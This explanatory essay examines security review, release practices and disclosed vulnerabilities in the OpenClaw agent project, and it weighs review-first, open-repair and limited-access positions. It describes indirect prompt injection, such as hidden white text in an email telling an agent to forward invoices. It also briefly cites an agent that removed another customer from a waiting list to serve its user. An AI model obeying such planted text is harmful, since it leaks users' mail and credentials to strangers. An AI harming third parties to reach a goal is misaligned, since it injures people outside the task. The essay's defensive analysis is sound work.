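# Security review and release practices in fast-growing open-source AI agent projects

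## What these projects are and what users entrust to them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending mail, for a user. For example, an agent asked about an unpaid invoice can find it in the mailbox, send a reminder and put a follow-up in the calendar, whereas a chatbot would only draft the reminder. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such programs, also requires that an agent keep its state between conversations and be able to act without the user approving every step.

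Anyone may read an open-source agent's code, copy it and propose changes. AutoGPT made the idea popular in 2023. The best-known open-source agent is now OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, and the user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat app. Cline writes code inside a programmer's editor, and developers use Microsoft Agent Framework and PraisonAI to build their own agents. The question is whether such a project, after a few months of very fast growth, can responsibly hold its users' passwords and keys without a formal security review.

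A message to OpenClaw first reaches the gateway, the process that connects the chat channels, the model and the tools, and lets the user control the agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The gateway checks the sender and routes the message to the agent's runtime, which gives the model the request along with memories of earlier conversations. The model picks a tool, such as the command line, a file or the web browser. The runtime runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next tool until it judges the job finished. Users can give the agent new abilities by adding skills, which contain instructions and sometimes code. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills.

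### What each token allows

A credential is a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on an account. An agent needs one to access a user's mailbox, for example, because mail providers don't give access to unauthorized programs. The user signs in once, the provider issues a token (a long string of characters), and the agent sends that token with every request. The provider can limit what the token permits, but it generally can't tell whether the user, the agent or a thief initiated a given request.

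OpenClaw promotes its software for checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and running coding agents. Take a freelance web developer who wants all of that, plus help with billing, and connects four accounts:

| Account | A token that can only read | A token that can also write |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read and search every message, old invoices and password-reset links included | Send mail as the user, delete messages |
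| Calendar | See where the user will be, when and with whom | Create, move and cancel meetings, invite people in the user's name |
| Code host | Copy private code and any passwords left in it | Change the code, and with wider permissions alter build scripts or publish releases |
| Payment service | See customers, balances and past payments | Charge customers, issue refunds, sometimes send money out |

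Providers divide these permissions differently, and a careful user can often get a narrower token than the right-hand column suggests. The mailbox needs the most care because other services send password-reset links there. Anyone who can read it can often take over the other three accounts, unless those accounts require a second login factor. A plain card number is worse in one respect, because it has no permissions to narrow. Sims writes in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that some OpenClaw users have handed over their card numbers.

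The agent can also reach more than these tokens. OpenClaw's README warns that tools in the main session run directly on the user's machine unless the user configures a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Without one, an agent with a command line can read most of what its user can read, including credentials the user never meant to share. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, published by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, lists passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies among the things OpenClaw needs to work as designed. The list is roughly accurate as a description of what the agent can reach on an ordinary laptop, but it overstates what the agent needs to run, which is little more than a chat account and a key for a model.

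In the normal setup, these tokens stay on the user's machine and OpenClaw's maintainers never see them. The project "holds" credentials in the sense that the code running next to them is whatever the maintainers last published.

### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text in a message, web page or file that a model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. In the direct form, an attacker writes to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, without contacting the agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes a web page and finds hidden text there telling it to disclose what it knows. Similarly, an email to our freelancer might include a line in white type telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to a given address. If the agent obeys, the request looks normal to the mail provider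 because it comes from the right program with a valid token.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to act on the outside world. Padmanabhan (2026) points out in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* that OpenClaw has all three. So does practically any agent that is useful for handling email. In January 2026, Steinberger himself described prompt injection as a problem that the whole industry had yet to solve.

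Security engineers would normally address this with a trust boundary, a point where a system must check data or requests before acting on them. But a language model takes in the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. OpenClaw's developers instead draw their main boundary around the person. Their security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and recommends separate gateways with separate credentials for people who do not trust each other.

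### From a weekend project to 388,000 stars

The project began as WhatsApp Relay, a tool Steinberger built over a weekend. He then called it Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on the AI company Anthropic's chatbot Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and settled on OpenClaw within three days. When he announced that name on OpenClaw's blog, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. He also wrote that it had grown far beyond what he could maintain alone and that he had been adding maintainers "over the last few days".

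In mid-February he joined OpenAI, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported on the 15th in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. He said on his own site, steipete.me, that OpenClaw would stay open source and move to a foundation. According to Li and colleagues, by 3 March it had 250,829 stars and had overtaken React, a library used by many websites. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives the latest figures, which are about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks (copies of the repository under other accounts) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) by 26 August 2026. That is an average of around 290 commits a day over nine months.

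Star counts don't measure users, because a star is a bookmark that anyone can add with one click without installing anything. The other available numbers are not much more reliable. TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) gave an estimate of 2.3 million downloads in a month, but one person or automated build can download a program many times. Li and colleagues repeat figures of more than three million monthly users and 500,000 running copies as of April. That makes six users per copy of a program designed for one person each, which is hard to explain unless hosted versions account for the difference. They also report no Fortune 500 customers, but free software has no customer list to check, and Steinberger says companies run it in production. It seems safe to say that a great many people use OpenClaw, but nobody has published a good count of them or any count of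 the mailboxes connected to it.

### How a change reaches the user's machine

Code from each of those commits can end up running alongside someone's tokens. A commit usually starts as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes into a project or publish its releases, accepts or rejects it. Anyone may open a pull request, and OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had opened several hundred at once. Software screens them first. In a spring 2026 post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger named CodeQL, Semgrep and Codex Security, which search code for weaknesses, among the checks that run before a merge.

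A maintainer then reviews the change and can reject it, ask for more or rewrite it. OpenClaw's maintainers often rewrite changes. OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* requires reviewers to understand the problem before accepting the fix, check the places where outside input enters, and not treat passing tests as a substitute for understanding. During review, a person is supposed to ask what the change does and why anyone would want it. If a malicious change gets through, most of the remaining checks are tests.

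Then a maintainer merges the change into the main code. Other maintainers can object beforehand or undo it later. OpenClaw's *New Maintainer Guide* (2026) forbids maintainers from merging their own non-trivial work without review, although a written rule does not technically prevent them from doing so. Once the checks pass, a bot called ClawSweeper may merge small changes that the maintainers already trust.

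The build turns merged code into an installable package. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, an automated workflow tests installation and upgrades on Linux, Windows and macOS. If a test fails, the release lead decides whether to block the release or, if the failure looks random, rerun the test at most twice. Known malware in a dependency (a package by someone else that OpenClaw relies on) also stops the release. Most of these tests check whether the software works, so software that secretly copies a token to a stranger's server could still pass them.

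OpenClaw publishes its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. A designated person must approve publication, and permission to merge code does not include the authority to do so. Steinberger once made every release himself and now shares the job with another employee of the OpenClaw Foundation. According to OpenClaw's *Release Branches*, the project releases the core package through trusted publishing, which uses a short-lived identity token issued to a named build workflow instead of a stored password or token. Someone who copies a maintainer's files will therefore not find a lasting npm password for the core package. The maintainers never replace a published version, so they have to publish a new one to undo a bad release. The registry's operator can remove a malicious package, but usually some people have already installed it by then.

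Users are the last people who can stop a bad change, which they can do by not updating. Releases normally go to beta testers first and then to the stable channel. Users who prefer to wait can choose the extended-stable release, a maintenance line of the gateway from the last completed month. The maintainers retire that line when the main code moves into the next month. Waiting gives other people time to find problems, but it also means running older code. Very few users could judge a new version by reading its code.

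A supply-chain attack reaches users through software they trust, by corrupting a package, a dependency or a release. The attacker may try to get a bad change through review, or avoid review by taking over a dependency or stealing publishing access. Skills bypass the project's review and release process because their developers publish them on ClawHub, and users install them from there.

### What makes a security review formal

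A formal security review is an examination by people independent of the code's developers, with a stated scope and method, recorded findings and checked fixes. Independent reviewers do not share the developers' assumptions or their reasons to want a clean result. Readers can see from the scope and method which parts the reviewers examined and how thoroughly. Recorded findings let others check the work. The fixes need checking because a first repair often closes one route to a flaw and leaves another open. A review covers only one version of the code, so it has to be repeated. At 290 commits a day, OpenClaw's code gains nearly 9,000 commits in the month after a review.

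Everyday code review is much narrower. The reviewer looks at one proposed change at a time, so a weakness that arises from two harmless-looking changes made months apart may not be visible in either. Scanners cover all the code, but mainly detect kinds of mistakes that someone has already described. People who report bugs choose where to look, and no one records which parts went unexamined. A month without reports might mean that the code is sound or that researchers were busy with something else.

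A security advisory is a report of a vulnerability in a project, which the maintainers may publish or close as invalid. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, so that vendors and users know they mean the same flaw. The Hacker News covered an early example in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, which let a malicious link take over the gateway. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Steinberger fixed it in a release on 30 January 2026.

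OpenClaw's plan for a security review is a serious effort that has most of the necessary parts but lacks one or two. On its security page, OpenClaw promises a manual review of the entire codebase, along with scanning, live attack tests and a study of the architecture. It also promises to fix all critical and high-severity findings before disclosure and to publish a summary afterwards. However, Jamieson O'Reilly, the professional penetration tester in charge of scope and oversight, also holds the project's security role, and the plan does not name outside reviewers or set a date for a second round. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a September summary, describes a later outside review by the security firm Trail of Bits, with a stated method, 24 confirmed vulnerabilities and fixes in named releases. By then, people had been connecting their accounts to OpenClaw for most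 of a year.

People who agree on all these facts disagree about whether the users acted reasonably. Supporters of *review first* believe users should keep sensitive accounts away from an agent until independent reviewers have examined its code and checked the repairs. Supporters of *open repair*, including Steinberger, believe public code, outside reports and quick fixes make an agent safe enough while people are already using it. Supporters of *limited access* argue that no review can rule out a flaw or a successful prompt injection, so users should grant an agent only those permissions whose abuse they could tolerate.

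## The case for keeping sensitive accounts away from unreviewed agents

Supporters of reviewing agents before giving them access to sensitive accounts argue that users cannot tell whether OpenClaw's code is bad. Their argument does not depend on showing that it is. They say a wrong guess does more harm with an agent than with most other software, because an agent connects accounts that people used to secure separately and nobody can undo what a thief has already done with a stolen credential.

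### Many accounts behind one program

Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, objects that a single assistant now connects systems that organizations have historically secured separately. Connecting them is ordinary use of the product, since OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, as Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March.

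Connecting one agent to several accounts makes it more likely that an attacker takes them all at once. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting into each of the freelancer's four accounts in a given year, and the four break-ins are independent. The chance of losing all four is then one in 100 million. If an agent holds tokens for all four and has its own 1% chance of being compromised, that chance rises to about one in 100. The expected number of lost accounts only doubles, from 0.04 to about 0.08, but the losses now tend to happen together, which makes recovery harder because people usually recover one account through another. The real difference is smaller, because a thief who gets into a mailbox can often use it to get into the other accounts even without an agent.

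*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that an attacker who compromises the agent gains access to every credential it uses. The way early versions stored credentials made this worse. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reported that the program, then called Moltbot, kept them in clear text in one folder and that "deleted" ones could survive in backup files. OX Security sells protection against such problems, but ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, a notice from Thailand's national cyber-emergency team, relays a similar finding from another security company, Hudson Rock, that malware that steals browser passwords can also take OpenClaw's configuration files and keys.

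OpenClaw had no extensive security testing before release, according to IMDA, so users who could not judge the code had little other basis at first for deciding whether to trust it. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) explains that anyone who hosts an agent also takes on security work that the provider of a managed service would otherwise do. In a one-person business, the owner has to do the work that a security team would handle in a large company. In NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says AI companies add features so fast that the security community struggles to keep up.

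Revoking a stolen token stops the thief's next request, but it can't retrieve mail the thief has already copied, and banks can reverse only some payments. According to Microsoft, a thief with a valid token can also approve further access or schedule new tasks, which may remain after the token is revoked. The thief's requests go through the normal interfaces and often resemble the agent's ordinary work, so the user may notice them late or not at all.

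### A link that gave away the control token

OpenClaw's users can control the gateway from a web page that stores an access token, and anyone with this token can send the gateway commands. Before version 2026.1.29, the page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the token there without checking that the user had chosen it. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting a user to click a link containing the address of the attacker's server. This flaw, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8.

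Keeping the gateway off the internet did not prevent the attack. Most users' gateways accept connections only from the same computer, but the user's browser runs on that computer, and the gateway did not check which website had started a connection. A malicious page could therefore reach the gateway through the browser. Anyone with the token could also turn off approval prompts and move commands out of the sandbox. Mav Levin, the researcher credited with finding the flaw, told The Hacker News that those defenses were meant to guard against a misbehaving model, and that users might wrongly rely on them to stop this kind of attack.

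A design review normally follows each secret through the program and checks who can choose where it goes. In this case, whoever wrote the link could choose the destination. Someone reading the code piece by piece could easily miss that. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published by Levin's employer, depthfirst, traces the leak to three operations in three files: saving the address, connecting to it and sending the token, each of which is safe alone. The firm sells the code scanner that flagged the pattern, so it has a reason to stress how well hidden the flaw was, but the code it printed supports the description. Another person found and reported the same bug, which suggests that a competent reviewer would have found it too.

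The repaired page prompts the user to confirm a new address before it connects. On 2 February, Belgium's national cybersecurity agency told users to install the fix immediately (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, *Critical vulnerability in OpenClaw allows 1‑click remote code execution*, 2026). Depthfirst advised anyone who suspected a leak to replace their tokens too, since the update did not protect tokens that had already leaked.

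### A login that allowed unlimited guesses

The ClawJacked vulnerability followed four weeks later. The gateway normally limited failed logins, but it exempted connections from the same computer, and any website open in the user's browser could make such a connection. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a test in which a web page tried hundreds of passwords per second. At that speed, a page could try a whole list of common passwords in less than a second. Once it found the correct password, the page could register as a trusted device, because the gateway silently approved new devices that connected locally. An attacker could then instruct the agent, read its logs and run commands on connected devices.

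The attack depended on a guessable password. Users could also protect the gateway with a long random token, which would take too long to guess. Oasis Security sells software for managing agents' access, and its report ends by recommending the product. Still, OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the finding as high severity. They released a fix, version 2026.2.25, on 26 February, according to The Hacker News (2026).

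A local connection proves only that some program on the computer opened it, and that program may be a browser running strangers' code. Steinberger had already explained in his advisory on the link flaw that a victim's browser could carry an attack to a gateway that listened only locally. Yet the gateway still exempted local connections from its password limit. A design reviewer who had used that advisory to look for everything else that assumed local connections were safe would probably have found ClawJacked. This is the best evidence in this episode for reviewing first. People who report bugs usually describe the one they found, so someone has to be assigned to look for related bugs.

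Both firms demonstrated the attacks in their own tests and reported no victims. The lack of reported victims is weak reassurance for ClawJacked, because the gateway did not log failed password guesses from the local machine.

### What authorities and employers advised

Employers reacted first, mostly by keeping OpenClaw off work equipment. Financial News (2026) reported in February that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted it. Kakao said in its notice that it was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. Kakao has also connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for AI tools, according to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw*. A company can consistently offer customers a connection that it won't risk on its own network, but Kakao's restriction did not mean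 that it thought nobody should use the software.

In China, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, some of whom said that staff who had already installed it had to report it for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that the ban covered some employees' personal phones if they used the company network. Hong Kong also told its government departments not to install the program, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026).

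Advice to the public was generally milder about installing the program and just as strict about data:

- **Netherlands, 12 February.** The data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents, citing data breaches and account takeovers, as PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers* (2026) reported. ThaiCERT describes the warning as aimed at organizations whose systems handle sensitive data.
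- **Hong Kong, 16 March.** The privacy commissioner's office, in a statement by PCPD (2026), told users to grant only the minimum access a task needs, to avoid administrator rights and not to hand over sensitive data such as identity documents, bank account numbers and passwords arbitrarily.
- **China, 22 March.** The national cyber-emergency center and an industry association advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, virtual machine or container, without administrator rights, and to keep private or sensitive data out of it, CGTN (2026) reported. Draft guidelines from a standards committee followed within days. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* lists encrypted credentials and manual approval of high-risk actions among their recommendations.
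- **Singapore, 14 May.** IMDA advised companies to keep the open-source version out of mission-critical systems, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It recommended separate accounts and credentials made only for the agent. It also wrote that the aim was not to avoid such agents but to use them within clear limits.

On 19 February, Microsoft issued some of the bluntest guidance, classing OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and calling it unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. It advises organizations that must evaluate OpenClaw to use an isolated machine, dedicated credentials with few rights and only non-sensitive data, and to monitor the machine continuously and expect to rebuild it. For most environments, Microsoft thinks the right decision may be not to deploy it. Microsoft sells many of the controls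 listed in the guidance and develops its own agent software, but its basic advice requires no Microsoft product and closely resembles what the governments recommended.

The broadest document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It tells organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the document on 1 May, it also called for threat modeling and regular security assessments. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It gave the example of an agent that had removed another customer from a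 waiting list to get what its user wanted.

This evidence supports keeping sensitive accounts away from agents more strongly than it supports making security review the condition for access. The waiting-list case involved no attacker, and a review of the agent's code would probably not have prevented it. The six agencies' advice covers agents from large companies as well as OpenClaw, and all of it still applies after a product passes an audit. IMDA comes closest to recommending review first, because it cites the lack of testing and hardening as a reason for caution. Most of the other agencies recommend something closer to limiting agents' access.

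### Quick fixes, commercial rivals and everything else on the computer

Supporters of open repair can point out that the maintainers fixed both flaws quickly. The maintainers released the ClawJacked fix within 24 hours of the report, which Oasis Security called impressive for a volunteer-driven project. A company with a formal review process might well have taken longer.

But the 24 hours began when Oasis Security reported the flaw, and users had been exposed before that. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists every version before the January fix as affected by the link flaw. A fix also protects only those who install it. Version 2026.2.14, released about two weeks after the first repair, fixed a similar flaw in which one of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address without enough restrictions, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes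 another from July, which allowed the program to send gateway credentials to an address that the model had supplied. This flaw was narrower because the address had to be on the same machine, but it was the third reported in about five months in which OpenClaw did not properly check an address before connecting to it. Fast repair is valuable, but it evidently did not stop the project from repeating this kind of mistake.

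Another objection is that reviewed commercial products have flaws too. Trend Micro, which sells security products, compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found them largely on a par in most categories, apart from OpenClaw's persistent memory. The comparison covers what the agents can do and offers little evidence of how well their developers built them. It does show that anyone who refuses OpenClaw because of prompt injection should be wary of ChatGPT Agent for the same reason. But neither of the two flaws described above required fooling the model. A music player with a local server and a careless login could have had both, and reviewers were looking for such mistakes long before AI agents existed. A review can make these flaws less likely, even though it cannot stop a model from following instructions in a stranger's email.

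The strongest objection is that much of the software people already use has never had a formal review, including browser extensions, small mail programs and many of the open-source libraries inside commercial products. A rule against all unreviewed software would leave most computers close to useless, and hardly anyone who recommends the rule could follow it.

Supporters of requiring review first therefore need a narrower rule. It could cover programs that hold several credentials whose misuse the user could not undo, take in material from strangers, and act without asking for approval each time. A small mail program would usually be exempt, because it opens one account and sends only what its user writes. A browser extension that can read and change every page might be covered, and supporters would have to accept that to be consistent. The rule would also make the agent less useful. The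 freelancer could still give it a new mailbox and a spare calendar, but the agent could no longer find the unpaid invoice in the old mailbox.

Such a review would be useful even though OpenClaw changes quickly. A line-by-line reading of the code would be out of date almost immediately, but underlying assumptions change slowly enough for an outsider to examine. For example, the assumption that local connections are safe remained in place during a month in which the project had been told otherwise. Users should keep their email, code-hosting and payment accounts away from the agent until an independent reviewer has examined whose commands the gateway accepts and where it sends secrets, and has checked the fixes. Another vulnerability like ClawJacked would then be less likely, though the risk of the model following instructions hidden in white text in an email would be about the same.

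## The case that open development makes an agent safe enough

Supporters of open development accept that OpenClaw shipped with serious flaws, but they argue that public code exposed them and that the maintainers fixed them faster than a closed company would have. Steinberger made this case in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, his spring 2026 post on OpenClaw's blog. He wrote that nothing that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is safe by default, but that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open.

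His evidence is mostly a list of repairs. The maintainers fixed login bugs, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in how the program asks for approval. They moved functions out of the core into plugins, which leaves a corrupted dependency fewer ways to reach a user, and they began replacing secrets with references so that passwords don't end up in prompts or logs. Some fixes took features away from people who run OpenClaw alone on one machine, to guard against threats that mostly arise when several people share an agent. Nvidia also contributed engineering time, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided the Codex Security scanner.

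Much of this help came because OpenClaw was unusually famous for an open-source project. An equally open agent with 200 stars would probably have had no help from Nvidia engineers. Steinberger also doesn't compare OpenClaw with a closed product. That comparison would be hard to make, since companies seldom publish the security reports they receive or how long they took to act on them.

### Many readers, if they read

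The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known version of this argument in the 1990s, after studying how Linus Torvalds ran the development of the Linux operating system. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. Extra readers make it more likely that someone has the right knowledge or tool for a hard bug, though they don't make the bug itself simpler. An early version of Raymond's claim treated finding a problem and understanding how to fix it as one job. Torvalds corrected this, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

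Raymond also assumed that contributors select themselves. Anyone who had cared enough to use the program, run into a problem and work out a plausible fix probably had something useful to offer.

The main objection is that public code may have very few readers. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, was in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL from March 2012 to April 2014. Millions of websites relied on OpenSSL, which received about $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said the eyeballs "weren't really looking" in the case of the big open-source flaws of 2014.

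OpenClaw had some of the same trouble early on. In the project's first months, AISLE, a company that sells AI software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, said that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. AISLE's own system found 15 of the first 73 disclosed vulnerabilities. The company didn't need permission to inspect the code, which supports Steinberger's argument. But if one company found a fifth of the known flaws within a couple of weeks, other people had not been reviewing the code very closely.

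### Twelve reports a day

The crowd soon arrived. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories, or nearly 12 a day over 111 days. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 undecided. Steinberger gives separate figures for the reports with a critical rating, so the rest follow by subtraction:

| | All reports | Critical | All others |
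|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Undecided | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

Steinberger focuses on reports rated critical, which he says are the most likely to be nonsense. That seems right, although the 87% may be somewhat too high. If the maintainers lowered a critical report's rating before publishing it, it no longer counts as critical, whereas a report they closed probably kept its original rating.

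However, critical reports make up only a twelfth of the total. The project itself judged more than four in ten of the others valid, and it published nearly five vulnerabilities a day. The developers of curl, a decades-old program for transferring data, expected to publish about 50 in all of 2026. The two projects judge reports by different standards, but that alone can't explain why the agent project published about ten times as many in under four months as curl expected to publish in a year.

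The published flaws vary widely in severity. GitLab's database lists one in a script that only developers run and several in optional plugins for services such as Twitch. Another was in the Mac app, which showed only the first 240 characters of a message in its confirmation box and then ran the whole message. A further flaw let a website read cookies from the user's other browser tabs.

### Who decides that a report is invalid

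The maintainers who write and publish the code also decide which security reports are valid, using a written trust model that sets out what the program is supposed to allow. Many rejections are surely correct. Steinberger's examples include reports that plugins execute code and that someone with the access token can do harm. But a hurried maintainer could have dismissed ClawJacked on similar grounds, because that attack came through a local connection. Although OpenClaw's maintainers took that report seriously, nobody outside the project can tell whether they were as careful with the 746 reports they closed.

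Reports closed as "invalid" may also include duplicates of valid reports and real bugs that don't endanger anyone. About 43% of the security reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs.

Outside reviewers would need the closed reports, the maintainers' reasons for closing them, and the version of the code that each report concerned. Someone other than the maintainers would have to choose the reviewers. The reviewers would need to ask whether the maintainers had applied the trust model correctly and whether that model excludes dangers that users care about. The work would be manageable, because they could read all 95 critical reports and a random 100 of the other 651. If they found no mistakes in the sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of those 651 closures, or about 20 reports, were wrong.

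If the project rejects a finding, the reporter can already publish it or ask another organization to assign it a CVE number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* records an OpenClaw flaw to which an outside company, VulnCheck, assigned the number. OpenClaw had already published an advisory for that flaw, though, so the record doesn't show what happens when it rejects a report. The developers of curl have gone further by handling reports of low and medium severity in public since 26 October 2026, as Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anyone can comment on a pending decision or challenge a finished one. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a slightly longer head start. OpenClaw could publish its closed reports at less risk, since a report that really is invalid should be of no use to an attacker, but it would be sensible to have the sample checked first.

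### From junk reports to too many real ones

False reports take time away from real ones. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, OpenClaw's 746 invalid reports would have kept between two and nine people busy full time for 111 days. The actual time was probably lower, because a maintainer can dismiss a report like "plugins execute code" in a minute. According to Axios, OpenClaw itself made the problem worse for everyone, because almost anybody could now set up an agent to search projects for bugs and submit reports unaided. Many of the people behind these reports couldn't answer questions about them and hadn't done the work that Raymond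 assumed a contributor would have done.

Curl's bug bounty paid people for valid reports. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. LWN, a news site about free software, reported from one of his talks that he tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, and those he banned could open new accounts the next day. He ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

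Steinberger explained his own numbers by pointing to curl's experience, but that experience was already out of date. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. The number of reports had doubled since 2025, and the share he could confirm as vulnerabilities was back at 15 or 16%. Developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and about two dozen other projects told him they had noticed the same trend. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) also describe a marked improvement, although they still complain of duplicates and exaggerated severity ratings.

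The better reports also caused difficulties. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced as the *curl summer of bliss*. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). A researcher at Anthropic had found the worst of them with the company's OSS Scanner, an AI service that checks open-source code. That flaw could have let a malicious server run its own program on a user's machine, though only under conditions that Stenberg thought very hard to meet. In November the same service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected only four outright.

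In one way this strengthens the argument for open repair. Raymond needed thousands of volunteers, while a single company can now use a machine to read the whole program. But people still have to judge the reports and approve the fixes, and one of the most experienced teams in open source had to stop for a month. Rejecting reports quickly has also become riskier. A maintainer who dismissed a long AI-written report in 2025 was nearly always right, but maintainers who do the same now would discard real findings.

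Attackers can use the same tools, which affects whether publishing flaws is a good idea at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out when disclosure reduces the harm. Publishing a flaw along with its fix has a cost, because criminals then attack people who haven't updated. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else finds the flaw, but if criminals find it first, users suffer a period of secret attacks and then the public ones as well. Disclosure therefore pays when

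p × (C_secret + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that criminals rediscover the flaw and each C is the cost of that phase of attacks. If the secret phase does half as much damage as the public one, p has to exceed two-thirds. That would have been a demanding condition when a flaw might stay hidden for years. Now that several people with similar models often report the same flaw at about the same time, it is much easier to meet, and Steinberger's preference for finding and fixing flaws in public looks better than it would have 20 years ago.

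### How many flaws remain

A user can't tell from any of this how many flaws are left. A program whose developers have fixed 535 vulnerabilities might have had 600 or 6,000 to begin with.

Researchers try to estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from how fast people find new ones. In the simplest model that Rescorla used, a fixed version of a program starts with N flaws, and after time t people find them at a rate of N × b × e^(−bt), where b depends on how hard and how well they look. The rate is always b times the number of flaws still undiscovered. If it halves while the effort stays the same, people have found half the flaws, so a project that had found 535 by then would have about 535 left to find. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the model gives no finite estimate.

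Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly over the last few months, but he gave no monthly figures. Published advisories offer a rough substitute. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 by 15 April, in three waves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, counted 602 by 15 May. Together with Steinberger's total for 30 April, this gives:

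| Period in 2026 | Advisories published | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 |
| 1 to 15 May | 67 | 4.5 |

The publication rate fell sharply after February, then leveled off at about where it had started. Publication lags behind reporting, so incoming reports may well have dropped, as Steinberger says. Still, there is no sign in the numbers that vulnerabilities were running out by mid-May.

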